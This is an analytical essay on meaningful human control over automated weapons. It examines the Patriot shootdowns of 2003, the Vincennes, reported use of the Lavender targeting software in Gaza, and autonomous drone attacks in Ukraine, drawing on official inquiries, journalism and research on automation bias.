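Patriot is a ground-based system that finds targets by radar and shoots them down with missiles. Its job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track's transponder, got no reply and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

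Patriot's software recognises a hostile missile by its flight path and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile found around the world, which made them so broad that they fitted a descending Tornado. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

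The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting was risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming.

The Patriot crew probably learned very little from checking the transponder. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit displayed no warning of it. The battery could still query aircraft in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. In any case, the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria the software used, so the crew was repeating one of the machine's own tests and could easily have mistaken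 the result for independent confirmation.

The British report also describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that the crew was working apart from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. As relational theorists would expect, this independence made the crew less able to judge for itself, because it could not see the wider air picture that might have shown the Tornado to be friendly.

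Much less is public about the F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, also died, as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes. According to the Defense Science Board's published summary (2005), the Patriot system had classified his aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. The summary does not include how long the Patriot crew had to respond.

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" by the lack of resolve to fix it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles to engage and about 41,000 coalition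 flights.

In the board's account, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its engagements was against a friend. Its error rate per flight was low, with two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. At the same error rate but with 900 incoming missiles, only about one engagement in 450 would have been against a friend. A crew that trusts the system is therefore much more likely to be right in a heavy attack than in a quiet one, although its screen may look the same in both.

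The board considered Patriot's record against missiles a substantial success, but it wanted operators to have more control. SpaceNews, reporting on the summary, wrote that the systems had "too much autonomy", though the board did not use the word "autonomy".

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, came to a related conclusion. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his essay, summarises the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, criticises the Army for automating the system without enough thought for what this did to its operators, and for letting crews trust it uncritically. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. Freedburg (2017) describes the same weakness in airliners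 and cars, whose operators could not switch quickly enough from watching the computer to directing it. (Psychologists have studied the tendency to over-trust such systems, called automation bias, in experiments.)

### Whether "the human decided"

In both cases people set the goal. Governments sent the ship and the batteries, and their rules allowed crews to defend themselves. The crews readily adopted that aim as their own because they believed something was about to kill them.

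The cases differ most in whether people or software interpreted the situation. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could. People on the Vincennes misidentified the airliner as an F-14, influenced by a badly set display and a directive to assume the worst. In Kuwait, the software classified the Tornado as a missile, using criteria that people had written long before, and the crew saw the resulting classification.

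Rogers could refuse to fire, and he did when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His superior, who agreed to the attack by radio, had no data link to check the ship's reports. The authorisation steps built into Aegis did not help either, because such steps can ensure that a person acts without ensuring that he thinks about the target. Before the launch, a crewman pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, and the system blocked him because another officer had not completed the authorisation. That officer had no objection to firing but was pressing the wrong buttons.

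The Patriot crew could also have held fire, in the sense that nobody forced it to launch. But it had a minute to decide and no wider picture of the airspace, and it had been trained to trust the symbol on its screen. Its position was close to that of the gunner who shells coordinates and has no basis for refusing.

"The human decided" is a fair description of Rogers, who chose to shoot down what he wrongly believed was an attacking fighter. His was an ordinary mistake of fact, of the kind that military ethics has always had to judge by asking whether it was reasonable. The phrase describes the Patriot crew much less well. They decided to act on the software's label, which is not enough for a liberal account of responsibility because the reasons for the killing were in the software's criteria. The crew's control was at least mostly nominal.

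The inquiries held almost no one to account. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American, and said that Iran must share the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer had been at fault for not adequately checking what he told the captain. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

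*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules. The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the software's criteria, the training and the missing communications.

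None of this amounts to a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The transponder problem had appeared in repeated exercises, and someone sent a battery to war before its radios arrived. The people who made these decisions are more like Colonel Dreyer than Matthias's helpless manufacturer, because they knew of a risk or should have known. There were probably many of them, and an inquiry into a single shooting is poorly suited to judging decisions made over years.

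Responsibility can be assigned to the wrong people even when the software is plainly at fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers the Vincennes and the Patriot, looks for the causes of military accidents in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. It opens with the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew at first, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software.

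### Has practice lowered the standard?

After each accident, officials found that the crew had behaved acceptably. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think that such practice, repeated over decades, has changed what people accept as human control. Their report *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines automated features in 28 air defence systems and looks closely at several failures. Besides the Vincennes and the Patriot, these include the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. According to the publisher's summary (Drone Wars UK, 2021), 89 states operate air defences, so what counts as normal in this field affects much of the world.

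They argue that each generation of these systems shifted more of the work from the operator to the machine, until it seemed an adequate safeguard to have a person approve a target in seconds without knowing how the machine chose it. Governments now debating autonomous weapons already have this as a standard, though nobody had to propose it. Bode (2021) calls the result a problematic precedent for what counts as meaningful human control.

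In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss gives a theoretical account of how this could happen. He thinks people can get used to a way of using force, come to see it as normal, and only then treat it as appropriate. Scholars usually assume the reverse order, in which states deliberate about what is right, write a rule and then put it into practice, as they did when they banned anti-personnel landmines. Huelss draws on Suchman and Weber's view that agency is an effect of particular arrangements of people and machines, so a new arrangement can change the norm without anyone formally deciding to change it.

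The Tornado case fits the argument well. The Patriot crew met the Army's standard, which was to trust the system and fire early. The Vincennes is an awkward example because more deference to the machine might have saved 290 people. The ship had more information than earlier ships, and its captain fell back on what his colleagues told him.

To show that human control has diminished, Bode and Watts also need an earlier period when air defence crews had more of it, but an anti-aircraft gunner in 1943, firing into the dark at the sound of engines, did not have much. A study of famous failures can't measure how often operators stopped a bad shot, because those cases don't lead to inquiries. The Defense Science BoardVreacted to the Patriot shootings by demanding more human control, which suggests that the standard is not simply falling. The argument is persuasive about how a norm of human control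 could weaken, but less persuasive as a history showing that it did.

### Better training and better displays

On the opposing view, these were failures of engineering and training, and fixing them would let individuals use their own judgement again. Fogarty wanted the option of showing altitude on the large screens, which might have let Rogers see for himself that the aircraft was climbing. He also wanted the transponder display's range setting to follow the selected aircraft, which would probably have prevented the report of an F-14. For training, he suggested that missile exercises include target drones flying like airliners. The British board's findings on Patriot similarly support narrower criteria and practice in spotting false alarms.

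More training of the same kind would not have been enough. The Vincennes had the Navy's highest ratings for training and readiness before it sailed. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the crew picked out attacking aircraft amid ordinary air traffic, but mainly by using an encrypted military transponder mode. Airliners do not carry that equipment, so the method can identify a friendly fighter but cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy aircraft, which is what the crew later had to do.

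This view is strongest when a person has a few minutes to decide and the right information exists nearby, as on the Vincennes. It also agrees in part with the relational theorists, because it restores the captain's judgement by changing his screens and the people around him. When the operator has only a minute, much of the work of preventing errors has to happen before anyone sits down at the console. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect pilots without requiring the operator to judge anything. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that human control is sometimes impossible or an illusion, for instance when a ship must defend itself at superhuman speed, and that a person in the loop can make the results worse. That may be true when a missile is skimming the waves towards a warship, but it applies poorly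 where there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile and the machine's speed can also get a friendly pilot killed.

Even simple repairs can take years. The board called for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training in January 2005. In March 2018, Defense News reported that the manufacturer was working on a new control display, the system's "first new look in decades" (*Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'*).

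## Targeting software in Gaza and the person who approves

The Israeli intelligence officers who approved air strikes in Gaza in late 2023 did not have to act before a missile hit, as air defence crews do. Many of the people they targeted were at home with their families. Yet one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, according to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

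Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers, who described software called Lavender that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings that the army believes militants use. Both are decision-support systems that do not fire weapons, so the officers were in the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

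### From a few dozen targets to 37,000

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Someone had to cross-check the evidence that each man was senior, find out where he lived and establish when he was there, which was feasible for a few dozen people. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The army then decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank, although it didn't know who most of the junior members were.

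Lavender supplied the names. It was trained on data about known members, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The army set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. Abraham takes his examples of incriminating characteristics from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't name Lavender, but The Jerusalem Post reports that three people gave The Washington Post a very similar list of the characteristics Lavender used.

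About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and judged that Lavender had been right about 90 per cent of them. The army then approved the list for general use. After that, the sources said, officers had to treat a name on it more or less as an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. The only remaining check on a junior target was whether the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women, and an officer could do this by listening to the person's voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

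Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family's house. The army had also set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. For a strike on a junior member, the limit was up to 15 according to one source and up to 20 according to another, and it rose and fell during the first weeks. For some senior commanders, it was more than 100.

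The size of the list largely determined the pace. At 20 seconds a name, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour a name, fifty officers working eight-hour days would need three months. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's announcement on 10 November that it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day.

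A check on the target's sex catches very few mistakes. If the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women, the officer removes the 20 women and leaves 80 misidentified men among 980 targets. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these.

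The 10 per cent figure is doubtful. The sample tested affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", so the software could count as correct when it marked someone whom a lawyer would call a civilian. B. also said that officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when targets ran short. A lower threshold adds names with weaker evidence against them, so the sample's error rate probably understates the errors on those days. Sylvia (2025) points out that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well.

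### What the army denies and what nobody can check

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In a description last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it completely false that its data tools select targets autonomously. In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

| | Abraham's sources | The IDF |
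|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely each person is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identifies a target | For junior members, in practice, the software | Always a trained analyst, subject to approval by an intelligence officer |
| What the analyst checks | That the target is male | That the target meets the legal definition, after an independent examination |
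| How many civilians a strike may kill | A number fixed beforehand | Whatever a commander judges proportionate for that strike |

The two accounts may conflict partly because practice differs from the rules. Much of the IDF's account concerns its directives, and officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

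The claim that Lavender is simply a database is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. Abraham obtained footage in which the officer explains that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have been talking about a different program, but the Washington Post's sources said Lavender used scores too.

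The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*. In *‘NAZA’*, an article in +972 Magazine, the two directors say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that each potential strike got a NAZA number, which was the number of civilian deaths the IDF would accept. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports a longer rebuttal, in which the military denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths.

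i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports that a military official also said targeting has seven stages and the witnesses had all served in the first. If that is right, B.'s 20 seconds were only a small part of the process, and B. said that permission to bomb depended on a separate review of collateral damage. But the later stages protect a misidentified man only if someone in them checks his identity again, because a commander may weigh the expected civilian deaths conscientiously without learning that the target is also a civilian.

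Outsiders have no equivalent of the data tapes from the Vincennes. Fortune (2024) could not verify Abraham's sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully test such claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems, which it had not done when Sylvia wrote the paper in 2025. Outsiders have therefore not confirmed how many people on the list the army attacked, how often analysts overruled the software or whether 20 seconds was usual. The sources also disagree about dates. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior members stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. According to others, the army first approved the automatic use of the list at about the time E. said the bombing ended.

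Some critics think the reported design is enough to condemn the software. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak conclude that Lavender violates the law of war, in a legal analysis discussed in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Such judgments hold only if the design has been described accurately, but the description now comes from several sets of sources.

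Much less is public about the 2026 war with Iran, which Israel called Operation Roaring Lion. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* describes extensive use of artificial intelligence in the campaign. It quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen unit, on a network linking headquarters to soldiers, pilots and ships: "Today everyone is holding the same system with the same data." Bashi is praising the military's own technology, and his remarks don't establish who proposed a target in Iran or how long anyone had to approve it. Shared data could also weaken the checks. If headquarters and the pilot see the same wrong entry, their agreement doesn't show that it is correct, just as the Patriot crew in the Kuwait incident learned little by repeating the software's own transponder test.

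### A choice that meets every formal condition

If Abraham's account is broadly right, B. is a harder case for liberal autonomy than any air defence crew. He was a senior officer with the authority to approve or refuse. No missile was coming at him, and nobody threatened to shoot him if he refused. He knew that approval would probably lead to a bombing. He endorsed the arrangement, telling Abraham that the system had "proven itself", so his first-order and second-order desires, in Frankfurt's terms, seem to have matched. A court that asked only whether a moral choice was possible for him would have to find that it was.

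But almost all the information B. could have used to make the choice came from the system. It gave him one name at a time to accept or reject, and his evidence that the man was a militant was that Lavender had marked him. The pace was set by the length of the list and by superiors who, B. said, shouted at the officers for more targets. Captain Rogers on the Vincennes had a colleague who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and a nearby console that showed it climbing. B. could have refused a target, but he had little basis for doing so, and refusing at random would have spared people regardless of whether they were militants.

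B.'s defence resembles Raz's account of legitimate authority. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. On Raz's view, an officer may defer if doing so serves his own reasons better than using his own judgement. A grieving soldier's guess is an easy standard to beat, however, and the army's previous procedure had required officers to assemble evidence about each man. Another source defended the change on the grounds that a junior militant wasn't worth the time, so the army should accept the margin of error. That is a decision about how many mistaken deaths to tolerate, and B. did not make it at his desk.

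Elsewhere in the process, individuals made choices that fit the liberal picture well. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He said he did this "totally of my own accord" and in retrospect thought it a serious decision. People also approved the list after the sample check, lowered the threshold on slow days, and set the number of civilians who could be killed in a strike. Each of these people had more influence over who died than the officer listening for a man's voice, and probably more time to think.

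The goal came from higher up still. Ben Daniel cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel, who considers the war a genocide, thinks artificial intelligence closed this gap and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. In the same account, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude could have bombed without any software, so the anecdote supports only the narrower claim that the software helped to produce approvals.

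Senior officials have directed much of their response to the film *NAZA* at its directors. Israel's culture minister accused them of treason, and the chief of staff spoke of possible legal action against those involved in the film, Columbia Journalism Review reports.

### Nominal control and automation bias

B., who described himself as a stamp, was close to a textbook case of nominal human control, because he formally decided but had neither the time nor the information to judge. At a UN meeting on military artificial intelligence in Geneva, Bode (2026) linked such control to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and miss its mistakes.

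Automation bias and nominal control can occur separately. An officer with plenty of time may approve a recommendation because the last fifty were right, and an officer who deeply distrusts the software still has only nominal control if she has just 20 seconds and a voice recording to check it. In Gaza, policy probably explains more than individual psychology. B. said that officers did check at first, but stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. That looks like automation bias in the organisation. Afterwards, an officer who failed to catch a mistake was following the protocol.

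*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a test of automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after seeing a recommendation from either a human analyst or an artificial intelligence. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. Task difficulty and general trust in the technology also affected responses.

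That curve is awkward for armies, because a short course on artificial intelligence might move a sceptical recruit into the group that trusts it too much. This is a guess, though, because the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a task closer to the decision to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 participants acted as drone operators. They watched a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall which kind of symbol a particular image had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the level expected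 from guessing.

Neither experiment used intelligence officers, and nobody died if a participant was wrong. The participants also had evidence of their own, though many disregarded it when the machine's advice contradicted it. Officers in Gaza reportedly had hardly any evidence of their own. Advice that is right nine times out of ten is also harder to distrust than random advice. At that rate, an officer who approved 30 names a day would approve about three wrong ones, and he would never learn which unless someone checked who had been in the house.

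### Changing the approval step

Suppose Lavender marks a man because of how his phone is used, but he has since given the phone to his brother. An officer hears a male voice and approves the target. A few nights later, the tracking software sends an alert that the phone is at the brother's house.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that giving the officer more time would be enough. In *Death Machines* (2018) and later work, she argues that people keep their capacity for moral agency by exercising it, which involves hesitating over a decision and recognising the person it will kill. In her view, targeting systems present people as objects to process, at a speed that leaves little room for hesitation, and operators adapt to the system until they function as one of its parts. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), which she wrote with Neil Renic, compares autonomous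 weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing. They argue that such violence encourages people to devalue those they target and erodes the moral agency of those who kill.

Some of what Abraham heard fits Schwarz's claim well. One officer called the junior men "garbage targets". B. said of the killing, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But the same officer who spoke of "garbage targets" also thought these strikes more ethical than toppling high-rises for deterrence, and B. felt that killing over 100 civilians to reach one commander crossed a red line. They were still making moral judgements, even if the judgements changed little at the time. Officers who talk to a journalist are also a poor sample, because those whose moral sense had worn away would have had less reason to call him. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow operators over months or years.

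If she is right, the army should probably keep scores for individual people out of decisions to kill and make officers build a case about each man, as they did before the war, rather than improve the approval screen. An officer building such a case might well find out about the brother, but the army would have to accept far fewer strikes.

Ingvild Bode and colleagues share much of this worry but are more hopeful. They treat agency as distributed, meaning that it depends on how people and systems interact, and on decisions many people make long before anyone approves a strike. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit they wrote with 49 participants from around the world, divides a system's life into nine stages, from before development through procurement, testing, training and use in the field to retirement. By its definition, people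 exercise agency when they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. B. met the last condition, since he could block a name, but he hardly met the other two.

Several of the measures that they propose would bear on the brother's case:

- Developers and commanders set limits on a system's use early on. For Lavender, that could mean a minimum threshold that officers short of targets are unable to lower.
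- The person approving can compare the output with other data and intelligence. An officer might have to find something besides the phone that connects the target to the house.
- Users have a channel for challenging outputs and reporting problems to people who worked on earlier stages, so the team that trained the software would hear that phones keep changing hands.
- Staff record concerns and risks and pass them along the chain of command. An inquiry could then establish who had known about the phones.
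- Everyone from policymakers to operators gets continuing training on the system's limits and on how people tend to behave around it.

The measures come from surveys, interviews and workshops, so they represent informed opinion about what works. Governments in Geneva have a draft text before them, and Bode reads its provisions on human judgement as an attempt to stop human control from becoming nominal in the same way. Cross-checks would have been difficult in Gaza because they take time and the army wanted speed. Bode acknowledges that channels for challenging a system depend on an organisation that is open to feedback. An operations room where superiors shout for more targets doesn't sound open to feedback, and only someone with the power to accept fewer strikes could change that.

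Lukas Filler places responsibility on the person who approves the strike. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute, he argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which computation, confidence scores and procedure come between a leader and a killing, so that the leader experiences it as technically authorised rather than as his own act. Blame falls on the operators, while their superiors claim they knew too little.

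Filler wants commanders to treat a recommendation as one input to their judgement. He thinks acting on it without question is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. He also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A good log could show how the brother's name got onto the list and serve as evidence against the commander, but the log could not be held accountable for the death. If a commander cannot reliably understand how a system behaves in a given setting, he should not use it there.

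On this view, whoever authorised Lavender's list for general use is responsible for its mistakes as well as its correct identifications. The sample check makes this easier to argue, because a commander who has read that one name in ten is wrong cannot claim afterwards that a wrong name surprised him. He is in the same position as Colonel Dreyer, who read the warning in the aircraft's handbook.

Filler's position demands less at the approval step than it first appears to, because he also accepts that a commander may authorise attacks on a category of target within set limits and delegate only the execution. The arrangement Abraham describes had a category, a threshold and a maximum number of civilian deaths. A commander could accept full responsibility for all three without changing the 20-second check. Filler's model is the Navy captain who loses her command because her ship has a negligent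 collision while she is asleep. That rule works because navies investigate collisions and remove captains, so it would do little in an army that doesn't investigate when it approves the wrong name.

He adds that a commander who refuses to use a more discriminating tool can also have dirty hands, for accepting avoidable harm. The IDF makes a similar claim for its own software. It told The Washington Post, in a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald, that if anything the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. That could be true of each strike and still be misleading about the war because, as Ben Daniel argues, accuracy is not the same as restraint. If better software halves the civilian deaths per strike and the army then carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. An officer who reviews strikes one at a time cannot see that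 increase, however carefully she works, but the people who decide how many targets the army needs each day can.

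## Drones in Ukraine that chose targets inside an area picked by people

In two reported attacks in Ukraine, people picked an area or a site and sent drones there, and software selected what to hit. Nobody approved anything after launch, whereas in Gaza an officer approved each name that Lavender marked, however quickly. Any control that the people in Ukraine had over the killing came from what they decided before launch.

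### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described one of these attacks to New Scientist at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published the story on 10 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts the interview. Ukraine sent ten small four-rotor drones to the front with an autonomous setting called "Terminator Mode" switched on. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

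The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He supplies drones, so he has a motive to exaggerate what they can do. But the test he described would break Ukraine's rules, which ban the use of artificial intelligence in the final stage of an attack. Other officials at the event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

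People chose the place, the moment of launch and the setting. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the New Scientist story, describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area", so the kind of target seems to have been very broad. It is unclear who picked that area, how large it was or how long the drones could search it. The software chose which soldiers and which vehicle to attack. The later flight could show how many had died, but not whether one of them had raised his hands before he was killed, like the soldiers in Sparrow's thought experiment.

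### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence about the other attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published its investigation in August. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, and its software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building on the way and blew up beside it.

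Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. Drones of this type, the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Inside the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object it would attack.

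These findings come from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. The evidence that Russia sent autonomous drones to Zaporizhzhia is therefore stronger than the evidence that this drone was selecting its own target when it hit the building.

| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
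|---|---|---|
| What people settled before launch | An area, a time and the autonomous setting | A petrol station, a time and the kinds of object to attack |
| What the software settled | Which soldiers and which vehicle to hit | The final target at the station |
| Who could stop the attack after launch | Apparently nobody | Apparently nobody |
| What investigators could examine afterwards | The dead soldiers and the truck, seen from the air | Terrain images and target types on recovered computers |
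| Where the account comes from | One drone maker | Ukrainian investigators and New York Times reporters |

In the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is correct, but the software did not select the victims either. As far as anyone knows, it was steering towards propane tanks and steered badly, which a human pilot could also have done. The attack is therefore poor evidence on whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers, and better evidence about the people who chose to set off an explosive among propane tanks at a city petrol station. Unless the station was giving Ukrainian forces military support, directing an attack at it was unlawful, regardless of whether a person or the software picked the tank.

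Such attacks were still unusual in 2026. Meduza notes that both armies had widely used machine vision only to hold a drone on a target an operator had already chosen. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported in November that autonomous weapons were not yet widely used, although analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States had deployed them in Iran. Ukraine was testing its own systems in Crimea.

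### Control before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), who distinguishes weapons that extend a user's will from systems that the user offloads that will onto, thinks people can keep control of a weapon they cannot contact after launch. He uses Sean Welsh's terms to distinguish the firing loop, in which a weapon applies rules to what it encounters, from the policy loop, in which people decide those rules. Wood thinks meaningful human control requires people only in the policy loop.

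Some campaigners want a person to control every individual attack. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, because no weapon that works without supervision could meet the demand. It would also rule out many missile defences, which few people object to, and perhaps even shells that scatter smaller bombs over an area.

In his account, people control such a weapon by limiting what it can do. Some limits are physical, such as its range, and others come from where and when people use it. People can also set the targeting parameters, for example by requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence needed before an attack, or loading a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never strike.

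Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this could use it only at night, when builders and farmers are at home. If 30 tanks and 10 bulldozers are moving around an area by day, and the weapon is equally likely to attack any of them, a quarter of its targets will be civilian. If all 30 tanks but only one bulldozer are out at night, the proportion falls to about 3 per cent with the same software.

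Wood argues that if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do this, each strike follows from what he willed. If the weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake, he took a known risk, as a soldier does when he throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

Wood attaches conditions to the argument. The people involved must act in good faith and know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. They should confine it to a limited area and period, and it must not keep learning in the field. He also says a weapon under human control may still be wrong to use for other reasons.

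The argument applies fairly well to the Bakhmut test. Artillery crews have shelled areas for more than a century, and nobody thinks they gave up their judgement by doing so. If the commander had good reason to believe that only Russian troops were in the area, the drones did what he wanted and probably destroyed less than a barrage would have. He had a purpose and reasons for it, and he could have held back, which is most of what the liberal account requires.

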